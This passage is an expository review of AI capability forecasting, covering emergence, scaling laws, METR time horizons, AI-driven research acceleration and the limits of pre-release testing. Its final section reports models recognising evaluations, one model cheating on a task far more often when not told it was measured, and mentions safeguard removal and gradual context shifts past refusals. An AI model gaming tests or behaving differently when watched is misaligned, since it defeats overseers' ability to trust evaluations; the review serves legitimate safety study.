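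Evidence from small models supports the same conclusion. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly together. The study interprets this as a real reorganisation inside the network, since one badly chosen score would not easily explain simultaneous shifts in several measures.

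Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a pattern that might help predict when new abilities will appear. They compared the pre-training loss of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, with the checkpoints' results on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. Performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. This threshold appeared whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score, so using a continuous measure did not remove it on these tests. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, regards loss as a more fundamental predictor of abilities than the number of parameters.

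In principle, a developer could use this to forecast which abilities a planned model should have, by predicting the model's loss from the scaling law and comparing it with the threshold for each ability. But developers can only find a threshold using a model that has already crossed it. A company can therefore use the method to predict when its next model will match abilities a competitor's model already has, but not when it will gain an ability that no earlier model had.

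### Forecasts from other tests and from smaller models

Another approach starts from existing models' scores. Ruan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as "observational scaling laws", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines how it works. Forecasters collect many models' results on many benchmarks. They then use a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to condense these results into a few numbers for each model that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They put those numbers into a scaling law in place of model size to predict a score on another task. This lets researchers use models that other people have already paid to train.

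Kearns found that the main number extracted this way is largely a stand-in for the size of the model. In his analysis of public leaderboard results, the method also fitted its original benchmarks too closely, because it treats every score as exact even though benchmarks contain mislabelled questions and material from models' training data. His alternative, which separates size from capability and allows for measurement error, predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately. These findings come from a master's thesis in which he compared his own model with a rival's, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation. With either method, a forecaster needs a test for the ability in question and some models' results on it.

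In *Predicting emergent capabilities by finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task where larger models show a jump in performance. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the ability then appeared at a smaller scale in some cases. This suggests that the smaller models could have learned the task but had seen too few examples of it. A developer could use the shift in scale to estimate how large a model would have to be to pick up the task without the extra training.

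This is the most promising of these methods for an ability that no model yet has, because it does not need a larger model that already succeeds. However, the developer must first identify the task and collect training examples for it. For a dangerous task, that means teaching a model to do it, so the experiment itself needs security. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the ability could be far off or the examples could be poor.

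### The luck of a training run

All of these methods assume that a model's size and training determine what it can do. Zhao and colleagues (revised February 2026) tested that assumption by training models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. On one task, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between.

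A skill can seem to appear suddenly even when the chance of learning it rises gradually with model size, because each model either has the skill or lacks it. Suppose the chance that a training run produces a model with the skill rises from 10% to 40% to 70% to 95% over four model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might see two failures and then two successes, and conclude that the skill requires the third size. Another laboratory using different random seeds might first find it at the second size.

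Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests with continuous measures and still found the two groups. The skill also became learnable in networks smaller than those in which most runs succeeded. For addition, successful runs first appeared when a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that let a network relate one token to another), and became more common as the networks grew. These results count against the mirage camp's claim that a smoother measure removes every jump, and against the emergence camp's assumption that a skill first becomes possible at the scale where the jump appears.

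The evidence from larger models is less direct, because training many copies from scratch would be too expensive. The team took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, reset the last layers to random values, and continued the training 80 times with different seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training material, runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored almost nothing on MMLU and a group that at least matched random guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently avoided the failing group. But much of the difference between the groups came from whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a very different skill from hacking or designing a pathogen. Nobody knows how much frontier models vary in this way, because companies do not train the same one repeatedly.

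If capabilities do vary between models of the same scale, finding no dangerous ability in one company's model is weak evidence that another company's model lacks it. If five companies each trained a model with an independent 30% chance of acquiring some ability, the chance that at least one model would have it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A regulator would need to test every model rather than approve all models of a given size after testing one.

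### Emergence as complexity science uses the word

Some complexity scientists think the dispute uses the wrong concept. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that suddenness and surprise have little to do with emergence. In their field, a property is emergent when a system reorganises, whether abruptly or gradually, so that a shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it will flow, without tracking individual molecules.

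Under this definition, even a steep rise in benchmark scores is not evidence of emergence. Researchers would have to show that the network had formed new internal representations that are simpler than its billions of weights and account for its success. Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, but consider emergent intelligence unproven. They define intelligence as using a few general ideas to solve many kinds of problem, whereas a calculator only has many separate functions.

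The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees. He argues that the abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics and biology, because they arise from many simple units working together and nobody can derive them from the units' individual behaviour. He points out that neural networks are extremely sensitive, citing an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the weights afresh.

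The definitions have opposite implications for prediction. Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence makes a system easier to predict and control, because it supplies a short description of the system. Havlík thinks emergence helps to explain why prediction is practically impossible. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that he overstates the difficulty, since the odds of learning a skill can change gradually even when the outcome of a single training run depends on chance. Governance still lacks a short description for most dangerous abilities. For example, nobody can yet name a few internal quantities whose values would show that a network is about to become good at hacking.

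### A forecast for one known mechanism

Researchers do have something like that for one modest ability, a language model's ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. If a rare name follows a certain word on the first page, a model can predict the name when the word comes up again. The mechanism behind this, an induction head, finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next. It depends on a simpler component, a previous-token head, which forms first. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as its induction heads formed.

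In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the simpler component, the previous-token head, as an early warning. He trained 30 small networks, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language, and they acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training run. The order in which the networks crossed this threshold almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired the ability. Training loss predicted that order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already happening.

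He then fixed the rule and used it to predict a 300-step window for each of a set of new networks. The ability appeared within the window in 10 of 10 cases with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different language. However, the 975-step gap more than doubled when he halved either the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, or the number of examples per update. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm fairly consistently came about 84% of the way to the ability. The revised forecast therefore multiplies the alarm time by 1.19, so an alarm at step 5,000 would put the ability at about step 5,950. This version passed a further test on five new networks.

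Howe also trained networks that could never acquire the copying ability, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm gave no false warnings in these at first. But when he designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten networks where copying was blocked. He then changed the alarm to also require an early sign of copying behaviour, and the combined version gave no false warnings in any of the 33 blocked networks.

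The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, who ran it on one consumer graphics card. Howe registered his predictions in advance, but in his own public repository rather than with a third party. He does report his failures in unusual detail. In earlier experiments on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples, a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms stopped giving advance warning when he changed the training recipe. Another signal seemed to give more than 34,000 steps of notice but then failed its confirmation test. Companies change their training recipes constantly, so these failures are at least as relevant to them as the success.

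Howe does not claim that his method works for frontier models. He notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a frontier laboratory has only one run to learn from and no blocked versions to compare it with. He suggests that companies build a library of blocked runs. Even if the 15% carried over to frontier models, which nobody has shown, it would give about two weeks' warning in a hundred-day training run, enough to pause and test a model but not to prepare hospitals or repair a country's software.

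### What developers can and cannot predict

Developers can predict a planned model's pre-training loss well. They can also predict its average performance across a broad range of tasks, though less precisely. Individual abilities are much harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for loss with much less conclusive research on specific tasks. Two years later, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Researchers can sometimes estimate roughly when an ability will appear if they have already identified it, have a graded test for it and, preferably, know of a precursor.

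That estimate is a model size, a loss or a training step, not a date. A forecaster still has to guess when somebody will train the model, which depends on money, chips and competition. The estimate may also be too late, because most of this research concerns pre-training, and models can gain abilities afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, without any gradual improvement from scale.

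All of these methods begin with a test that somebody has written, so they cannot detect an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Ganguli and colleagues showed how easily an ability can go unexamined when they tried out language models as recommendation systems, a use that researchers seldom studied at the time. The models could make recommendations with very little explicit training data, and larger models did it better. Anyone who tested for this trend could have found it, but no choice of measure would have revealed it without a test.

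The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and that they still disagree about how unpredictable it is. For dangers that have already been identified, developers can score each step of a dangerous task, use enough questions to detect rare successes, and repeat the tests during training instead of waiting until the end.

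## How far ahead can AI progress be forecast?

People who build safeguards need to know when a dangerous ability will arrive, but scaling laws alone cannot predict the date. Forecasters who estimate dates plot models' results against release dates and extend the line, ask panels of experts, or write a detailed scenario and check events against it. They mostly ignore what happens inside a neural network.

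### Trend lines

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of four hours means the model succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may need only minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and when β is 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

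METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the online commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

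The research group Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found it in three, including the ECI and METR's horizon. It reached the same conclusion whether it counted only record-breaking models or all the main releases, but it could not estimate the growth rate precisely from the data.

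Both methods need tasks that the best models still fail. If a model passes nearly everything in a suite whose longest tasks take eight hours, its horizon could be ten hours or a hundred. METR (2025) was in roughly this position by November 2025. Most of its tasks took eight hours or less, models had solved many of them, and staff were building longer ones. A year later METR published results on a harder suite, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warned in their title that abilities were getting harder to measure.

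Longer tasks also tend to be less well defined, which makes them hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review account of the new suite, reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to all research work assumes that these weaknesses will disappear at the same rate.

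OpenAI has proposed measuring AI progress by perplexity, which does not depend on a fixed set of questions that models could eventually answer in full. *AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so, like the loss, it does not show which abilities a model has.

### How experts and scenarios have done

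In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' median answer was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

Experts sometimes overestimate AI too. In the survey that accompanied the Hong trial, they expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. One plausible explanation is that forecasters underestimated what models could do on a well-defined test and overestimated what people could do with the models' output. Two cases are not enough to establish that, but a regulator would be unwise to correct every expert forecast in the same direction.

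The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Later assessments of *AI 2027* conflict. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. But Zvi is judging its predictions about how fast a company improves its models, while Naam is judging those about how reliably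 a model finishes a job on its own. Both could be right if researchers gain a lot from AI assistants that often fail.

### How much warning a trend gives

If an ability doubles every d months and the dangerous level is F times today's level, the lead time is d × log₂F months. When F is 16, the dangerous level is four doublings away.

| Dangerous level, as a multiple of today's | Doublings | Lead time if each takes 7 months | Lead time if each takes 4 months |
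|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 4 | 28 months | 16 months |
| 64 | 6 | 42 months | 24 months |

Nobody knows the value of F for any route to collapse. The lead time depends on the logarithm of F, so even a large error in F causes only a limited error in the lead time. If F is a quarter of what a regulator thinks, the regulator has two fewer doublings in which to prepare. A shorter doubling time is worse for long plans because it shortens every doubling.

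Legislation is slow by comparison. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, about 51 months later. In that time, an ability that doubles every seven months grows about 150-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 7,000-fold. A legislature working at this speed would have to start while the ability was still that far below the dangerous level, when few politicians would find the danger convincing. Governments can pass emergency laws much faster, and the AI Act was an unusually broad statute negotiated among 27 countries. Even so, 16 months is a short time to draft a law, set up an agency and hire people who can test a frontier model.

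### When the trend line breaks

These calculations assume a constant doubling time. The main reason to doubt that assumption is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their own successors and each generation would shorten the wait for the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict that AI will advance as much within months as it would in many years at the current rate.

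If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, four doublings take about 12 months (4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + 2.05). Even an endless series of these doublings would take only 20 months, at which point the curve would become vertical, so in reality the trend would have to break before then. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, because good ideas become harder to find, four doublings take about 23 months. The two cases differ by less than two months at the second doubling, which a noisy benchmark could easily hide.

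AI can speed up AI research without fully automating it, because an assistant that helps human researchers work faster also helps them build the next assistant sooner. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility. METR also gave little weight to the report's staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

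### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether acceleration has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. They also conducted about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

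METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Progress on it since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

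METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but warned that this figure was uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

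Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

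Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and applies to any company in this position, so companies will often have the most reason to withhold the most useful evidence about acceleration.

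METR also says its estimate could be too high, because AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR adds that the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and because AECI has sometimes understated real-world effects. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, relays two more results. If they are correct, other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The figure of 1.4 would mean that some of Anthropic's acceleration was its own and not the industry's.

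### What a doubled pace would imply

A company's researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two for its overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

AI progress comes from training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to become twice as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

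Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that output is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute stays the same, a two- to threefold speed-up therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate for October 2026 to about ten times as much labour.

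She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and Cotra's result changes a lot with her assumptions. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experimental compute, the exponent would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the four-to-nine range would become roughly three to five.

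Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier used a different method, based on the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions, and the one about the value of a line is doubtful because AI can easily write long code.

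Cotra's extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that such extrapolations combine. He thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for full automation of AI research, but only moderately support the idea that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, more capable models must supply more research labour, the labour must produce more research despite limited computing power, and the research must produce more capable models. Davidson sees much stronger evidence than before for the first link. He argues that a doubled pace rules out the most severe computing bottlenecks but not ones that appear later.

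### OpenAI's figures and the case for slower progress

In November 2026 OpenAI published data in *Research acceleration* on how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

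Agents' performance varied greatly by type of work. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Converting index scores into METR-style horizons gives estimates 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, close to Naam's OpenAI figure, but a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Two data points are weak evidence for a curve, but the gap between these horizons shows how much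 a forecast depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs at least 80%, while an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept much less.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would add 20 months to a forecast if the doubling time is four months, or 35 months if it is seven. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmarks. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will become steadily less useful for predicting when AI can do research alone. However, five months of data from one company are too few to settle whether the gap is widening.

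Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. It conflicts with METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and the evidence that might settle the disagreement is largely redacted. The cause matters for forecasting because spending has to slow when investors' money runs out, while a feedback loop would not stop for that reason alone. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it was not confident and changed its view several times during the assessment.

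McCandlish has promised an analysis by Anthropic of its own pace, including where the company stands against the thresholds in its safety policy. Such reports matter because outsiders may see an acceleration late. Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up was 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. One of the unreleased models had finished training in July and was still internal in early November, a delay of at least three months. With a doubling time of four months, a regulator who waits for public releases would miss most of a doubling before seeing the model.

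## What can testing show before a model is released?

Forecasters can estimate roughly when a dangerous ability will arrive, but somebody still has to check whether a particular model has it. AI companies mostly plan to check before release, using dangerous-capability evaluations. These can produce strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but evidence that a model is safe is much harder to get.

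### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of how an AI could help someone do harm. If the threat is a criminal gang breaking into a company's network, the relevant abilities include finding flaws in software and moving from one computer to the next.

Evaluators can't responsibly test this on a real company, so they build a proxy task, a safe exercise that needs similar skills. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two kinds from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to get a hidden piece of text. A "cyber range" is a whole practice network, and AISI divides one of its ranges, The Last Ones, into 32 milestones. Evaluators must also isolate these exercises from real systems, which they sometimes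 failed to do in 2026.

The next step is elicitation. Evaluators give the model tools such as a command line, and choose how much it may write, how many attempts it gets, and whether to tell it when an attempt fails. They may also use a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker could find a way past refusals. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that removing a model's safety mechanisms can cost as little as $200.

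A hacking task is easy to score because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. McFadyen's team used another language model to grade answers to open-ended exam questions.

Finally, somebody has to judge how serious a real threat the score indicates, and whether it crosses a threshold in the company's policy. A model that solves 60% of practice tasks does not have a 60% chance of succeeding in a real attack. Its chance could be lower, because a practice network may have no staff who would notice an intruder, or higher, because a real gang could add its own skills to the model's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. In the Hong trial, for example, models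 that could supply expert-level laboratory instructions did not clearly help novices to carry them out.

### What a failure rules out

If a model completes a task, it can do that task, provided it did not remember the answer or fool the grader. If it fails, the evaluators know only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, likewise argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a test configuration unless it specifies how those abilities were elicited.

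Even under fixed conditions, a model that fails a task thirty times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate compatible with the failures at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

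| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | Expected successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last row describes a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses. A test of 1,000 attempts would miss it 99% of the time, but a million uses would produce about ten cases. Ten cases would be tolerable for most faults in a consumer product, but even one might be too many for an ability that could contribute to a collapse.

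These figures assume that the test resembles real use, but attackers do not choose prompts at random. Someone who needs 100,000 tries to find a method that works can then reuse or share it, and the next person may succeed every time. Random sampling is a poor way to find out whether any workable method exists, which is what matters for deliberate misuse.

### Under-elicitation

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on the number of tokens, or units of text, it may process. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. The margins of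 error on both averages are almost as large as the gains, and the mathematics sample contained only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the maximum budget added only 0.3 points.

The hacking results are more worrying because they don't show the most that any of the models could do. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at the limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore underestimate newer models by more than older ones, and so underestimate how fast models are improving.

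Feedback also affects how much a larger budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it did not. Hackers can often see right away whether a break-in has worked. Somebody following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait days to learn that a step had failed, so a test with instant feedback is more realistic for hacking than for biology.

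McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve across budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a minimum. Some developers accept this in principle. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But there is no established method for deciding how much margin a developer should leave above the measured score.

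### Gains that arrive after release

An evaluation before release also cannot include tools that nobody has built yet. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that do not come from a better base model. They distinguish gains from more computing power at the time of use, from added software and specialised training, and from assets the developer does not have, such as classified data on software flaws.

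The clearest example of added software is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Goemans and colleagues also cite a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Once someone publishes how to build such a system, others can copy it for far less than it costs to train a model. Earlier research found cases in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

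Extra running time can also let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A government might approve an open-weight model because it performs worse than a restricted one, and users could later close the gap by running it for longer.

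Large numbers of agents can also collude, miscoordinate or set off cascades of errors in ways that no test of a single model would reveal. Financial markets are an obvious risk, since many agents might react to the same signal at once.

One objection is that the base model still limits what software and running time can achieve, and Big Sleep itself relied on a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best model sets the upper limit, cheaper methods let more people reach a dangerous level below it. This matters greatly for pandemics, because a single capable group might be enough to cause one. Their paper offers no new measurements, so it is unclear how large these gains are in dangerous fields. It proposes giving other companies in the supply chain more responsibility, as a complement to testing models. Google DeepMind, where most of its authors work,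 could benefit from that change.

They suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do. This is a better question because testers can at least try to match a stated budget. They also want developers to retest released models whenever a new technique appears. This would work for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but for an open-weight model a later test could only warn people.

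### Tests that have become too easy

For several years, companies could argue that their models were safe because the models failed dangerous tasks. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how that argument began to weaken. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored roughly 79%.

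If a model scores high on such a test, the company can no longer use the test to argue that the model could not help make a weapon, though the score does not prove that it could. Like METR's older tasks, the test stops tracking progress once models pass nearly all of it. Evaluators then need harder tasks or experiments with people, both of which take longer to prepare.

METR's Lawrence Chan told Transformer that companies would have to move from arguing that an AI cannot do dangerous things to arguing that it cannot do them under close scrutiny. Evaluators must then test the safeguards by looking for any conversation that gets past them, and the rule of three applies to that search as well. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real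 situations. A model might refuse a direct request but comply after a user gradually changes the context.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well models do this and how recognisable individual tests are. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months.

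A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed. The complaint is fair, because readers cannot correct a safety score without knowing how much awareness raised or lowered it.

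A common fear is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment consistent with this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task measured behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

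Researchers at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

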